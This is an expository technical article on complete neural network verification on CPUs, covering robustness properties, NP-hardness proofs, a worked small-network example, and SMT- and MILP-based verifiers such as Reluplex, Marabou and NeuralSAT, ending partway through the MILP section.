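# Complete neural network verification on CPUs: methods and comparative performance

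## What does a complete verifier decide, and why is that hard?

Neural network verification applies formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically, to trained neural networks. It aims to guarantee a property for every input in a given set, such as every image that differs from one photograph by less than a stated amount per pixel. Testing does not give this guarantee, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs and a test can only cover finitely many of them. Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change so small that a person may not see it. König, Bosman and colleagues (2023), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, give the example of a network that detects traffic signs for a self-driving car,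 where such an error could be fatal.

Given enough time and memory, a complete verifier either proves that a network has a given property or produces an input that violates it. Many verifiers are incomplete, meaning they prove some true properties quickly and give up on others. The earliest verification attempt known to Bunel, Lu and colleagues (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2020) dates from 2001 and handled networks with one hidden layer. Methods for less trivial networks followed around 2017. Four families of algorithms perform complete verification on CPUs: solvers for logical formulas over arithmetic (SMT), mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), branch and bound, and the propagation of exact sets. Since 2020, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared problems.

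### Networks and properties

A feed-forward neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of biases and an activation function. With weights W, biases b and the activation ReLU (rectified linear unit), the layer computes

z = Wx + b,  a = ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

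where the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron, with z as its input and a as its output. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The last layer normally has no ReLU.

Each neuron in a fully connected layer has a weight for every entry of the previous layer, whereas each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch and shares one set of weights with the others. A 3×3 filter on a 28×28 image produces 676 neurons from nine weights and a bias, so a convolutional network with few weights can still have many neurons. Bollig fits convolutional layers into the general definition by setting the missing weights to zero, which makes the mathematics of verification the same for both kinds of layer. In this example, the resulting matrix has 529,984 entries, of which at most 6,084 are non-zero.

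An input-output property pairs a set of inputs C with a condition P on the outputs. It holds if every x in C leads to an output f(x) that meets P. C is most often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and P a combination of linear inequalities. The best-known case is local robustness. For an input x that the network assigns to class c, and a distance ε, it requires

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every class k ≠ c,

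where f_k is the network's score for class k. The l∞ norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of v, so each pixel may move by up to ε independently of the others. König and colleagues set ε = 0.012, a median of the values they found in the literature. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about three steps on a greyscale of 255.

With ten classes, robustness requires nine inequalities, one for each class that the correct class must outscore. Bunel and colleagues add layers to the end of the network that compute these margins and combine them into a single number, which is positive for all inputs in C exactly when the property holds. Examples with one output and one threshold therefore lose no essential generality.

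### What counts as an answer

Complete verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in C whose output violates P. They return one of two results, named with terms from logic: *sat* if a counterexample exists, so the property fails, or *unsat* if none exists, so the property holds.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A complete verifier must also settle every instance it supports, given enough time and memory, where an instance is one network, one property and one time limit. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a complete algorithm as one that never returns "unknown". That definition holds in theory, but König and colleagues add the practical condition that the run has enough resources to finish.

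In practice, a complete verifier may time out before it determines whether the property holds. A search that has ruled out counterexamples in 999 of 1,000 cases has not proved the property, since the last case may contain one. A long search for counterexamples that finds none is not a proof either. On instances where it times out, a complete verifier gives its user no more information than an incomplete one would.

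A sat result is also easier to check than an unsat result. Anyone can check sat by running the network on the reported input and looking at the output. Unsat is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The first layer is the same as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example, but the rest of the network is shorter. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

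It is true, because y never exceeds 2. For this network, checking the corners of the square is enough to prove that, because y is a sum of convex functions and a convex function on a square takes its largest value at a corner. The output is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners. This argument doesn't work if an output weight is negative, as many are in trained networks, so a general verifier needs another method.

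Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of these methods. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], so their ReLUs range over [0, 2], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the sum. The resulting bound, y ≤ 4, is correct but too weak, because the calculation adds two maxima that no single input attains together: z₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and z₂ only at (1, −1).

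A tighter method keeps z₁ and z₂ as functions of the inputs and replaces each ReLU by a region with straight sides. Suppose that a neuron's input satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU then consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains both is the triangle with those three corners, hence the name triangle relaxation. Its lower sides are a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Its upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l) and is zero at z = l. This gives

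a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same line for the upper bound, written in expanded form. For the lower bound, they use a single line, a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1, which is a weaker constraint but convenient to pass from layer to layer.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper side is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

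The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic does not account for, but the resulting bound of 3 is still above 2.5. The same triangles cannot give a tighter bound, because at the input (1, 0) both z₁ and z₂ equal 1 and the triangles allow each neuron to output 1.5, for a sum of exactly 3. The real neurons output 1 each. The relaxed problem therefore has a solution that violates the property even though the network satisfies it.

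If the property is instead y ≤ 1.9, the input (1, 0) refutes it by giving y = 2. The upper bounds 3 and 4 could not refute it, because refutation requires an input that violates the property, and an upper bound above 1.9 doesn't show that one exists.

| Property | Interval bound (y ≤ 4) | Triangle bound (y ≤ 3) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 4.5 | proves it | proves it | holds |
| y ≤ 3.5 | no answer | proves it | holds |
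| y ≤ 2.5 | no answer | no answer | holds |
| y ≤ 1.9 | no answer | no answer | fails at (1, 0) |

Neither bound distinguishes the true property in the third row from the false one in the fourth. Complete methods distinguish them by splitting the neurons' behaviour into cases.

### Why the cases multiply

The triangle loses precision only at unstable neurons, where the computed bounds l < 0 < u allow the input to take either sign. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and its output equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear formula represents it exactly.

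Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network. If we add another ReLU with input z₃ = 2.5 − y to the example, it is always active, because y is at most 2 and so z₃ is at least 0.5. But the interval bound on y only gives z₃ ≥ −1.5, and the triangle bound only gives z₃ ≥ −0.5, so a verifier using either bound has to treat the neuron as unstable.

Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function on the inputs that produce that on/off pattern. Finding its largest value there is a linear program (LP), which algorithms solve in polynomial time. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. In the example, all four possible patterns occur somewhere in the square. Thirty unstable neurons can give about a billion patterns, and a hundred about 10³⁰.

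Many of these patterns may not occur for any input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most w neurons each has a number of linear pieces that grows at most like w^(hd). With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron's input is zero along one line in the plane, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions, few enough for a computer to visit them all. With the 784 pixels of a 28×28 image as inputs, the same formula gives a number far above 2¹⁰⁰, the total number of patterns for 100 neurons, so it doesn't rule any out. Froese and colleagues also prove that plain enumeration of the pieces is close to the best possible general algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT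 takes exponential time.

### The proof of NP-completeness

The classical hardness proof also uses 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (X₁ or not X₂ or X₃), and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

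The search for a counterexample is in NP. The obvious certificate is the counterexample itself, which an earlier proof used. But Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that the inputs are real numbers and that the proof did not show why a counterexample would have a short description. They instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving one LP. Their argument also shows that verification takes polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

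To prove hardness, Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with v variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer of 2v + m ReLUs. Each variable Xᵢ becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

- Two neurons per variable compute ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ). This is the distance of xᵢ from ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1.
- One neuron per clause computes the ReLU of 1 minus the sum of the clause's three terms, with xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. The clause above becomes ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

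The output y adds the neurons of the first kind and subtracts those of the second. It cannot exceed v/2, and it equals v/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the property y < v/2 fails if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on all such networks would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Finding a counterexample is thus NP-complete. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is the complementary problem, which Bollig shows is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same result for several forms of l∞ robustness, so limiting a verifier to robustness would not make the worst case easier.

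Restricting the architecture does little to make the problem easier. The construction above uses only one hidden layer and one output. Narrow networks are hard to verify too. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, as long as the depth can grow. The proof encodes all the truth values of a formula in the base-4 digits of that input. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Its complexity with two or three neurons per layer is still an open question.

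### What this means for trained networks

Unless P = NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every instance. This limit concerns the worst instances of each size, and the proof uses networks that encode logical formulas, with weights that don't come from training. One might hope that the difficulty depends on those exact weights and disappears when they change slightly.

Soltanalian (2026) argues against that hope in a technical report, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. An adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 then shifts every weight and bias. If randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, as is standardly assumed, no complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network the adversary may pick. The proof builds networks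 whose distance from the threshold grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise hardly ever changes the correct answer. However, the adversary still chooses the network to which noise is added, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not cover typical trained networks.

Worst-case theory does not predict how many instances a verifier can settle in practice, so this has to be measured. König and colleagues ran five complete verifiers on ReLU networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). At least one verifier settled about three quarters of the MNIST instances and about two fifths of the CIFAR-10 instances.

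Bunel and colleagues observe that difficulty depends on ε as well as on network size, and the small example shows one way this happens. Consider the inputs within ε of the point (0.5, 0). With ε = 0.2, both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so both neurons are active, y equals 2x₁, and the exact maximum of 1.4 follows without any case split. With ε = 0.3, both ranges start at −0.1, and both neurons become unstable. The n in 2ⁿ counts the unstable neurons for one property, so a large network with a small ε may have fewer of them than a small network with a large ε. If a relaxation already proves the property, the verifier doesn't need to split on the unstable neurons either.

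### What running on a CPU means

A CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, has a modest number of cores, each of which can follow its own sequence of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. A verifier that runs on a CPU may use one core or many, with separate cases on separate cores. A limit on elapsed time therefore favours tools that use many cores. A limit on CPU time removes most of that advantage, because one hour on 16 busy cores counts as 16 hours. König and colleagues object on similar grounds to ranking CPU and GPU tools together, and add that an Amazon machine with a GPU and 32 CPU cores cost around 1.4 times as much as an equivalent machine without the GPU.

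Numerical programs on CPUs usually use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. GPU programs often use single precision, with 32 bits and about seven digits, because it is faster. Both formats round numbers, so a correct method can in principle still give a wrong answer.

A verifier that runs on a CPU can also use general-purpose solvers that have been developed over decades. An LP solver maximises or minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. A MILP solver does the same when some of the variables must be integers. An SMT solver determines whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. A verifier can pass a whole instance to a MILP or SMT solver, or run its own search and call an LP solver for each case. Its developers then don't have to write an optimiser, but the verifier's running time includes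 the solver's. Bunel and colleagues identify solving LPs as a bottleneck that can get considerably worse as networks grow, and König and colleagues report that MILP solving takes a lot of CPU time and memory.

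## How do SMT-based verifiers work?

An SMT solver combines two programs. A SAT solver chooses true or false for the logical parts of a formula, and a theory solver checks whether any numbers are consistent with those choices. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and for ReLU networks the theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. To verify a property, the solver takes the network, the input set and the negation of the property. Any solution is then a counterexample. For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the query is

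−1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,
z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,
a₁ = ReLU(z₁),  a₂ = ReLU(z₂),
y = a₁ + a₂,  y > 2.5.

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. A general-purpose SMT solver can encode each ReLU as a choice between active and inactive, but the SAT solver may have to try all 2ⁿ activation patterns of n neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed this worst case in practice and concluded that the encoding is usable only for very small networks.

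### Reluplex

Their own algorithm, Reluplex, postpones the choices for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and equations that express some variables in terms of the others. When a variable lies outside its bounds, simplex rewrites the equations (a "pivot") so that it can move that variable to its bound and change another to compensate. If no other variable has room to move, the constraints have no solution.

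Reluplex stores each neuron as a pair (z, a) and lets the two values disagree for a while. It then works as follows.

1. Simplex looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, treating each a as an ordinary non-negative variable. If there are none, this case is unsat.
2. If a = max(0, z) in every pair, the values describe a real run of the network, and the answer is sat.
3. Otherwise Reluplex picks a violated pair and changes z to match a, or a to match z. This can push other variables out of bounds, so it goes back to step 1.
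4. Once it has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into one case with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0.

Repairs can lead the solver to a counterexample, as with the false property y ≤ 1.9. Simplex works with non-strict inequalities, so the solver looks for y ≥ 1.9. Starting with all variables at 0, it raises a₁ to 1.9. Since z₁ is still 0, the solver raises it to 1.9 to match a₁, for instance by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. This makes z₂ = 0.1, so the solver sets a₂ to 0.1 as well. After these two repairs, and without a split, all constraints hold with y = 2, so (1, 0.9) is a counterexample.

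For y ≤ 2.5, the repairs never finish. Suppose simplex returns x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. The second pair is violated because z₂ = 0. Raising z₂ to 0.5 lowers x₂ to 0.5 and z₁ to 1.5, which leaves a₁ too large by 0.5. Lowering a₁ to 1.5 forces a₂ up to 1 to keep y at 2.5, so a₂ is again too large by 0.5. The mismatch can't disappear, because a₁ and a₂ must add up to at least 2.5 while z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at most 2. Reluplex splits on a pair after repairing it five times.

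It can avoid even that split by deriving bounds from the equations. Since a₁ = y − a₂, with y ≥ 2.5 and a₂ ≤ 2, we have a₁ ≥ 0.5. A neuron with a positive output is active, so a₁ = z₁. The same argument gives a₂ = z₂. Then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the answer is unsat. The interval and triangle bounds on this network, 4 and 3, were weaker because those methods work forwards from the inputs and don't use the negated property. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, derived bounds fixed all the rest.

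### The ACAS Xu experiment

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It uses an array of 45 neural networks that takes less than 3 MB of memory, replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB. Each network is fully connected, with five inputs (such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft), six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

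The Reluplex paper first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Among the general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight queries were satisfiable, so this comparison measures how quickly the tools find solutions, not how well they prove properties.

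The main experiment used ten properties, numbered φ₁ to φ₁₀, and gave 171 pairs of a network and a property.

| Property | Holds | Fails | Timeout | Hours for settled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: with a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| φ₂: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
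| φ₃: no "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| φ₄: the same for another such situation | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| φ₅ to φ₁₀: consistent advice in one input region, one network each | 4 | 1 | 1 | 99.8 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 pairs in about ten days of computation. The 35 failures of φ₂ were acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a discrepancy, also seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table. For φ₁ the solver made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns of a single network.

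Reluplex took much longer on larger input sets. In a separate robustness test on the same network, it needed 6 seconds to prove one point robust to changes of up to 0.01 per input, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Planet

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, which gives the SAT solver a larger role. It combines the SAT solver Minisat with the LP solver GLPK. Minisat sets neurons as active or inactive. Before each new assignment, GLPK checks whether the assignments so far are feasible, using the triangle relaxation for every undecided neuron. Bunel and colleagues point out that this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex, but that Planet has no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split first.

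Before the search starts, Planet uses the LP, with the negated property among its constraints, to minimise and maximise each neuron's value. On the small network, this step alone proves the property. The triangle bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y ≥ 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. Together with x₂ ≥ −1, this gives z₁ ≥ −0.5, and z₂ ≥ −0.5 by symmetry. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper side of each triangle tightens to a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

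Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi on 500 vehicle collision-prediction instances. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until he added Planet's relaxation to their input. With it, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the relaxation rather than its search method.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its current form. Like Reluplex, Marabou splits lazily, dividing a case only after it has tried and failed to solve it without splitting. Most of the changes since Reluplex concern what Marabou does within a case.

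Each time the search reaches a new case, Marabou recomputes the bounds on all neurons, which leaves fewer ReLUs to split. By default, it does this by passing linear lower and upper bounds through the layers. Marabou also represents a split as a change to variable bounds instead of a new equation, so it doesn't have to rebuild the simplex equations. Wu and colleagues found that this saves more than half of the simplex engine's running time.

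DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's pair-by-pair repairs as the default procedure. It adds up the violations of all the ReLUs into one cost and tries to bring that cost to zero within the convex relaxation, making some random choices as it searches (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*). In the small example, the cost is the total amount by which a₁ and a₂ exceed the true ReLU outputs. The true outputs add up to at most 2, so the cost can't fall below 0.5 when y ≥ 2.5. But a search that gets stuck at 0.5 doesn't prove that no lower cost is possible, because a better point might exist elsewhere. Marabou therefore still has to split, and it splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the cost.

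To use several CPU cores, Marabou divides an instance into independent parts, a method that *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) calls Split-and-Conquer. Each part gets a time limit. If a part exceeds it, Marabou divides that part again and gives the new parts a longer limit (*An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, 2020). For networks with at most ten inputs, such as ACAS Xu, Marabou splits the input ranges by default. For networks with more inputs, it splits on neurons, because the number of input boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To keep the two halves of a neuron split similar in difficulty, one heuristic chooses neurons whose polarity (u + l)/(u − l) is close to 0, meaning that their range extends about equally far on both sides of zero. Both neurons in the small example have polarity 0.

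The first version of Marabou supported ReLU and maximum functions, and version 2.0 supports more than ten types of non-linear constraint. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so they cannot be split into a finite set of linear cases, and Marabou refines a linear approximation of them step by step. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists convolutional, residual and graph neural networks among the supported architectures and CPU as the hardware, with no licence required. Marabou 2.0 can also produce proofs of its unsat answers.

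Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 instances, with one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour of CPU time per instance. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances, including 263 on which it was at least ten times as fast. On the other 317, the gain was less than a factor of two. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The instances came from applications for which researchers had already used Marabou, and the comparison does not show how Marabou performs against other verifiers. König and colleagues ran Marabou and four other verifiers under equal conditions.

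### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When they hit a dead end, they record the reason as a condition, called a clause, to avoid reaching it again. For example, if the solver finds that neuron 1 can't be active while neuron 5 is inactive, it adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", which then applies in every other branch of the search.

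NeuralSAT, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, builds a verifier around this mechanism. DPLL is a SAT algorithm from the early 1960s, and DPLL(T) is its extension with a theory solver T. NeuralSAT has one true/false variable per neuron, which is true if the neuron is active. It repeats a loop:

- It assigns every value that the clauses force. A clause forces a value when all but one of its parts are already false.
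- The theory solver checks the current assignment with an LP and with linear bounds on the network. It also fixes any neuron whose new bounds no longer include both signs.
- If a counterexample is still possible, NeuralSAT chooses a state for another neuron.
- If the check rules a counterexample out, NeuralSAT finds the choices responsible, adds a clause against them and goes back to an earlier point in the search.

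On the small network with y > 2.5, the loop runs as follows, with bounds computed forwards from the inputs.

| Step | Known or assumed | Bound on y | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 3 | a counterexample is possible |
| 2 | assume z₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | conflict; learn z₂ > 0 |
| 3 | z₂ > 0 | 3 | a counterexample is possible |
| 4 | z₂ > 0; assume z₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | conflict; learn z₁ > 0 |
| 5 | z₁ > 0 and z₂ > 0 | 2 | conflict with no assumption left: unsat |

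In step 2 the second neuron outputs 0, so y = a₁ ≤ 2. In step 3 the bound stays at 3 because the triangle for the first neuron still allows a₁ = 1 at the input (1, −1), where a₂ = 2 and the true value of a₁ is 0. In step 4 the first neuron outputs 0, so y = a₂ ≤ 2. In step 5 both neurons are active, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Clause learning saved no work in this example, because a solver that split on z₂ and then on z₁ would examine the same three cases. It helps when the solver has already split on irrelevant neurons. Suppose the network had ten more unstable neurons with no influence on y, and the solver split on those before z₁ and z₂. Without learning, it might refute z₂ ≤ 0 separately under each of their 1,024 activation patterns, whereas with learning it refutes z₂ ≤ 0 once, as long as it recognises that the ten earlier splits were irrelevant. A good splitting heuristic would have avoided those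 ten neurons, so clause learning helps most where the heuristic chooses badly.

Duong and colleagues illustrate how a solver finds the choices relevant to a contradiction. Suppose it has made six choices, the third setting v₅ to false and the sixth setting v₁ to true. Under the existing clauses, v₁ forces v₂, v₂ forces v₄, v₁ forces v₃ when v₅ is false, and v₃ and v₄ can't both be true. Tracing the contradiction back through these clauses leads to v₁ and v₅ alone, so the solver learns the clause "not v₁, or v₅". It returns to the third choice, discards the later choices, and immediately sets v₁ to false. NeuralSAT's initial clauses only encode that each neuron is active or inactive, so it must learn others from conflicts before its clauses can force anything.

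### When the clauses are short enough to prune

Shorter clauses are more useful because they exclude more on/off patterns. With n neurons, a clause of c parts excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ patterns, or 1/2ᶜ of them. In the small example, each learned clause has one part and excludes half of the patterns. A clause that lists every choice made so far excludes only the branch the solver has just finished.

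On the largest network in their benchmarks, with 62,464 neurons, Duong and colleagues found an average clause length of 16. They emphasise that one such clause can block 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns, but that is only one in 65,536 of all patterns, and the clause saves time only if the search would otherwise have entered the part it excludes. Ehlers saw this problem when running Planet on a network for MNIST digits. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel by up to 8% of the colour range could not turn a certain 3 into a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours, and its output showed that it was learning long clauses. A likely reason is that each neuron contributes only a little to the looseness of the bound, so a contradiction appears only after the solver has fixed many neurons.

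Shortening clauses takes extra computation. Planet uses elastic filtering, which lets the LP violate each on/off choice for a penalty, enforces the choice with the largest violation, and repeats until the enforced choices alone are infeasible. Only those choices go into the clause. Ehlers reports much shorter clauses, but every round requires another LP. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated LPs. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and extracts the relevant choices from the proof that Marabou has already built for the infeasible case. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adapts another SAT technique, in which the verifier tries out a neuron's state, finds which other neurons' states follow, and records each implication as a clause with only two parts.

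The evidence suggests that clause learning speeds up verification, but it doesn't isolate the effect well. On 60 hard instances with image classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. A restart discards all current choices but keeps the learned clauses. Both versions learned clauses, and Duong and colleagues tested no version without clause learning. The branch-and-bound verifier α-β-CROWN, which learns no clauses, solved all 60. On the small ACAS Xu networks, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each settled 184 of 186 instances. On larger convolutional networks, Marabou returned errors, while NeuralSAT solved most instances. But NeuralSAT also used different bounds and, for the large benchmarks, a GPU, so its lead there can't be credited to clause learning alone.

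*DeepCDCL* (2024) reports that its clause-learning verifier was faster than Marabou in most cases on ACAS Xu and MNIST, especially on unsat instances. This makes sense because only an unsat answer requires the solver to exclude every case. Clause learning in verifiers predates NeuralSAT. Ehlers describes Planet's SAT solver as learning clauses, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits both Planet and Reluplex with conflict analysis, although Duong and colleagues write that the two tools gave up the benefit of clause learning. NeuralSAT's newer contribution is combining clause learning with restarts and stronger bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that NeuralSAT's developers still entered it with this design and did not tune it to individual benchmarks.

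Learned clauses can also save work across queries on the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that a clause stays valid when the new query's allowed inputs and outputs are subsets of the old query's. In the small example, the clause z₂ > 0 from the query y > 2.5 stays valid for a smaller square of inputs, or for y > 2.7. It isn't valid for y > 1.9, because the input (1, 1) gives z₂ = 0 and y = 2.

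## How do mixed-integer programming verifiers work?

A MILP verifier gives every unstable neuron a binary variable, which is 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). Everything else in a ReLU network is linear, so the instance becomes one mixed-integer linear program. The verifier passes this program to a general-purpose solver, which maximises y over the input set. The property y ≤ 2.5 holds if the maximum is at most 2.5.

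### The encoding of one ReLU

For a neuron with input z, output a and bounds l < 0 < u, the encoding uses a binary variable δ and the constraints

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  a ≤ uδ,  δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 0, the fourth constraint forces a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The third becomes a ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is at least l. If δ = 1, the second and third constraints give a = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. So the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that many versions use in place of −l and u. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

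The solver first relaxes the problem by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns it into an LP. The fourth constraint then says that δ is at least a/u, and the third that δ is at most (z − l − a)/(−l). A suitable δ exists only if the first number is no larger than the second, and rearranging that condition gives

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) also note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that Ehlers used the relaxed encoding in Planet.

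On the small network, the first LP therefore gives the triangle bound of 3, attained for instance at the input (1, 0) with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.75. Since these binaries are fractional, the solver picks one and solves two LPs, one with it fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. Each LP is a node of the search tree, and the solver keeps branching where necessary.

| Binaries fixed so far | Largest y in the LP |
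|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| δ₁ = 0 | 2 |
| δ₁ = 1 | 3 |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 0 | 2 |
| δ₁ = 1, δ₂ = 1 | 2 |

After the solver has solved five LPs, no open case allows y above 2, so the property holds. For the false property y ≤ 1.9, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution where every binary variable is 0 or 1 and y is above 1.9, because such a solution is a real run of the network.

### Why tight bounds decide the running time

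The bounds l and u appear in the constraints, so the verifier has to compute them before the solver can start. If a neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 2, the relaxation allows an output of up to about 0.1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. With a single constant M = 2 in place of both −l and u, it allows an output of up to 1. Looser relaxations give weaker bounds at each node of the search tree, so the solver has to branch more often. With tight bounds, the verifier can also prove that some neurons are stable and remove their binary variables.

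Computing tight bounds takes time too. MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, can use three procedures: interval arithmetic, an LP over all earlier layers, and a full MILP over the same layers. In progressive bound tightening, it starts with the fastest procedure and stops once the sign of the neuron's input is certain, because tighter bounds don't help once a neuron is stable.

For the extra neuron from the small example, with input 2.5 − y, only the full MILP shows that the neuron is always active. The LP would be enough if the input were 3.5 − y, and interval arithmetic would be enough if it were 4.5 − y. The full MILP can take exponential time, but the verifier can stop it early and use the best bound found so far. In their experiments, Tjeng and colleagues used the LP but not the full MILP to compute these bounds.

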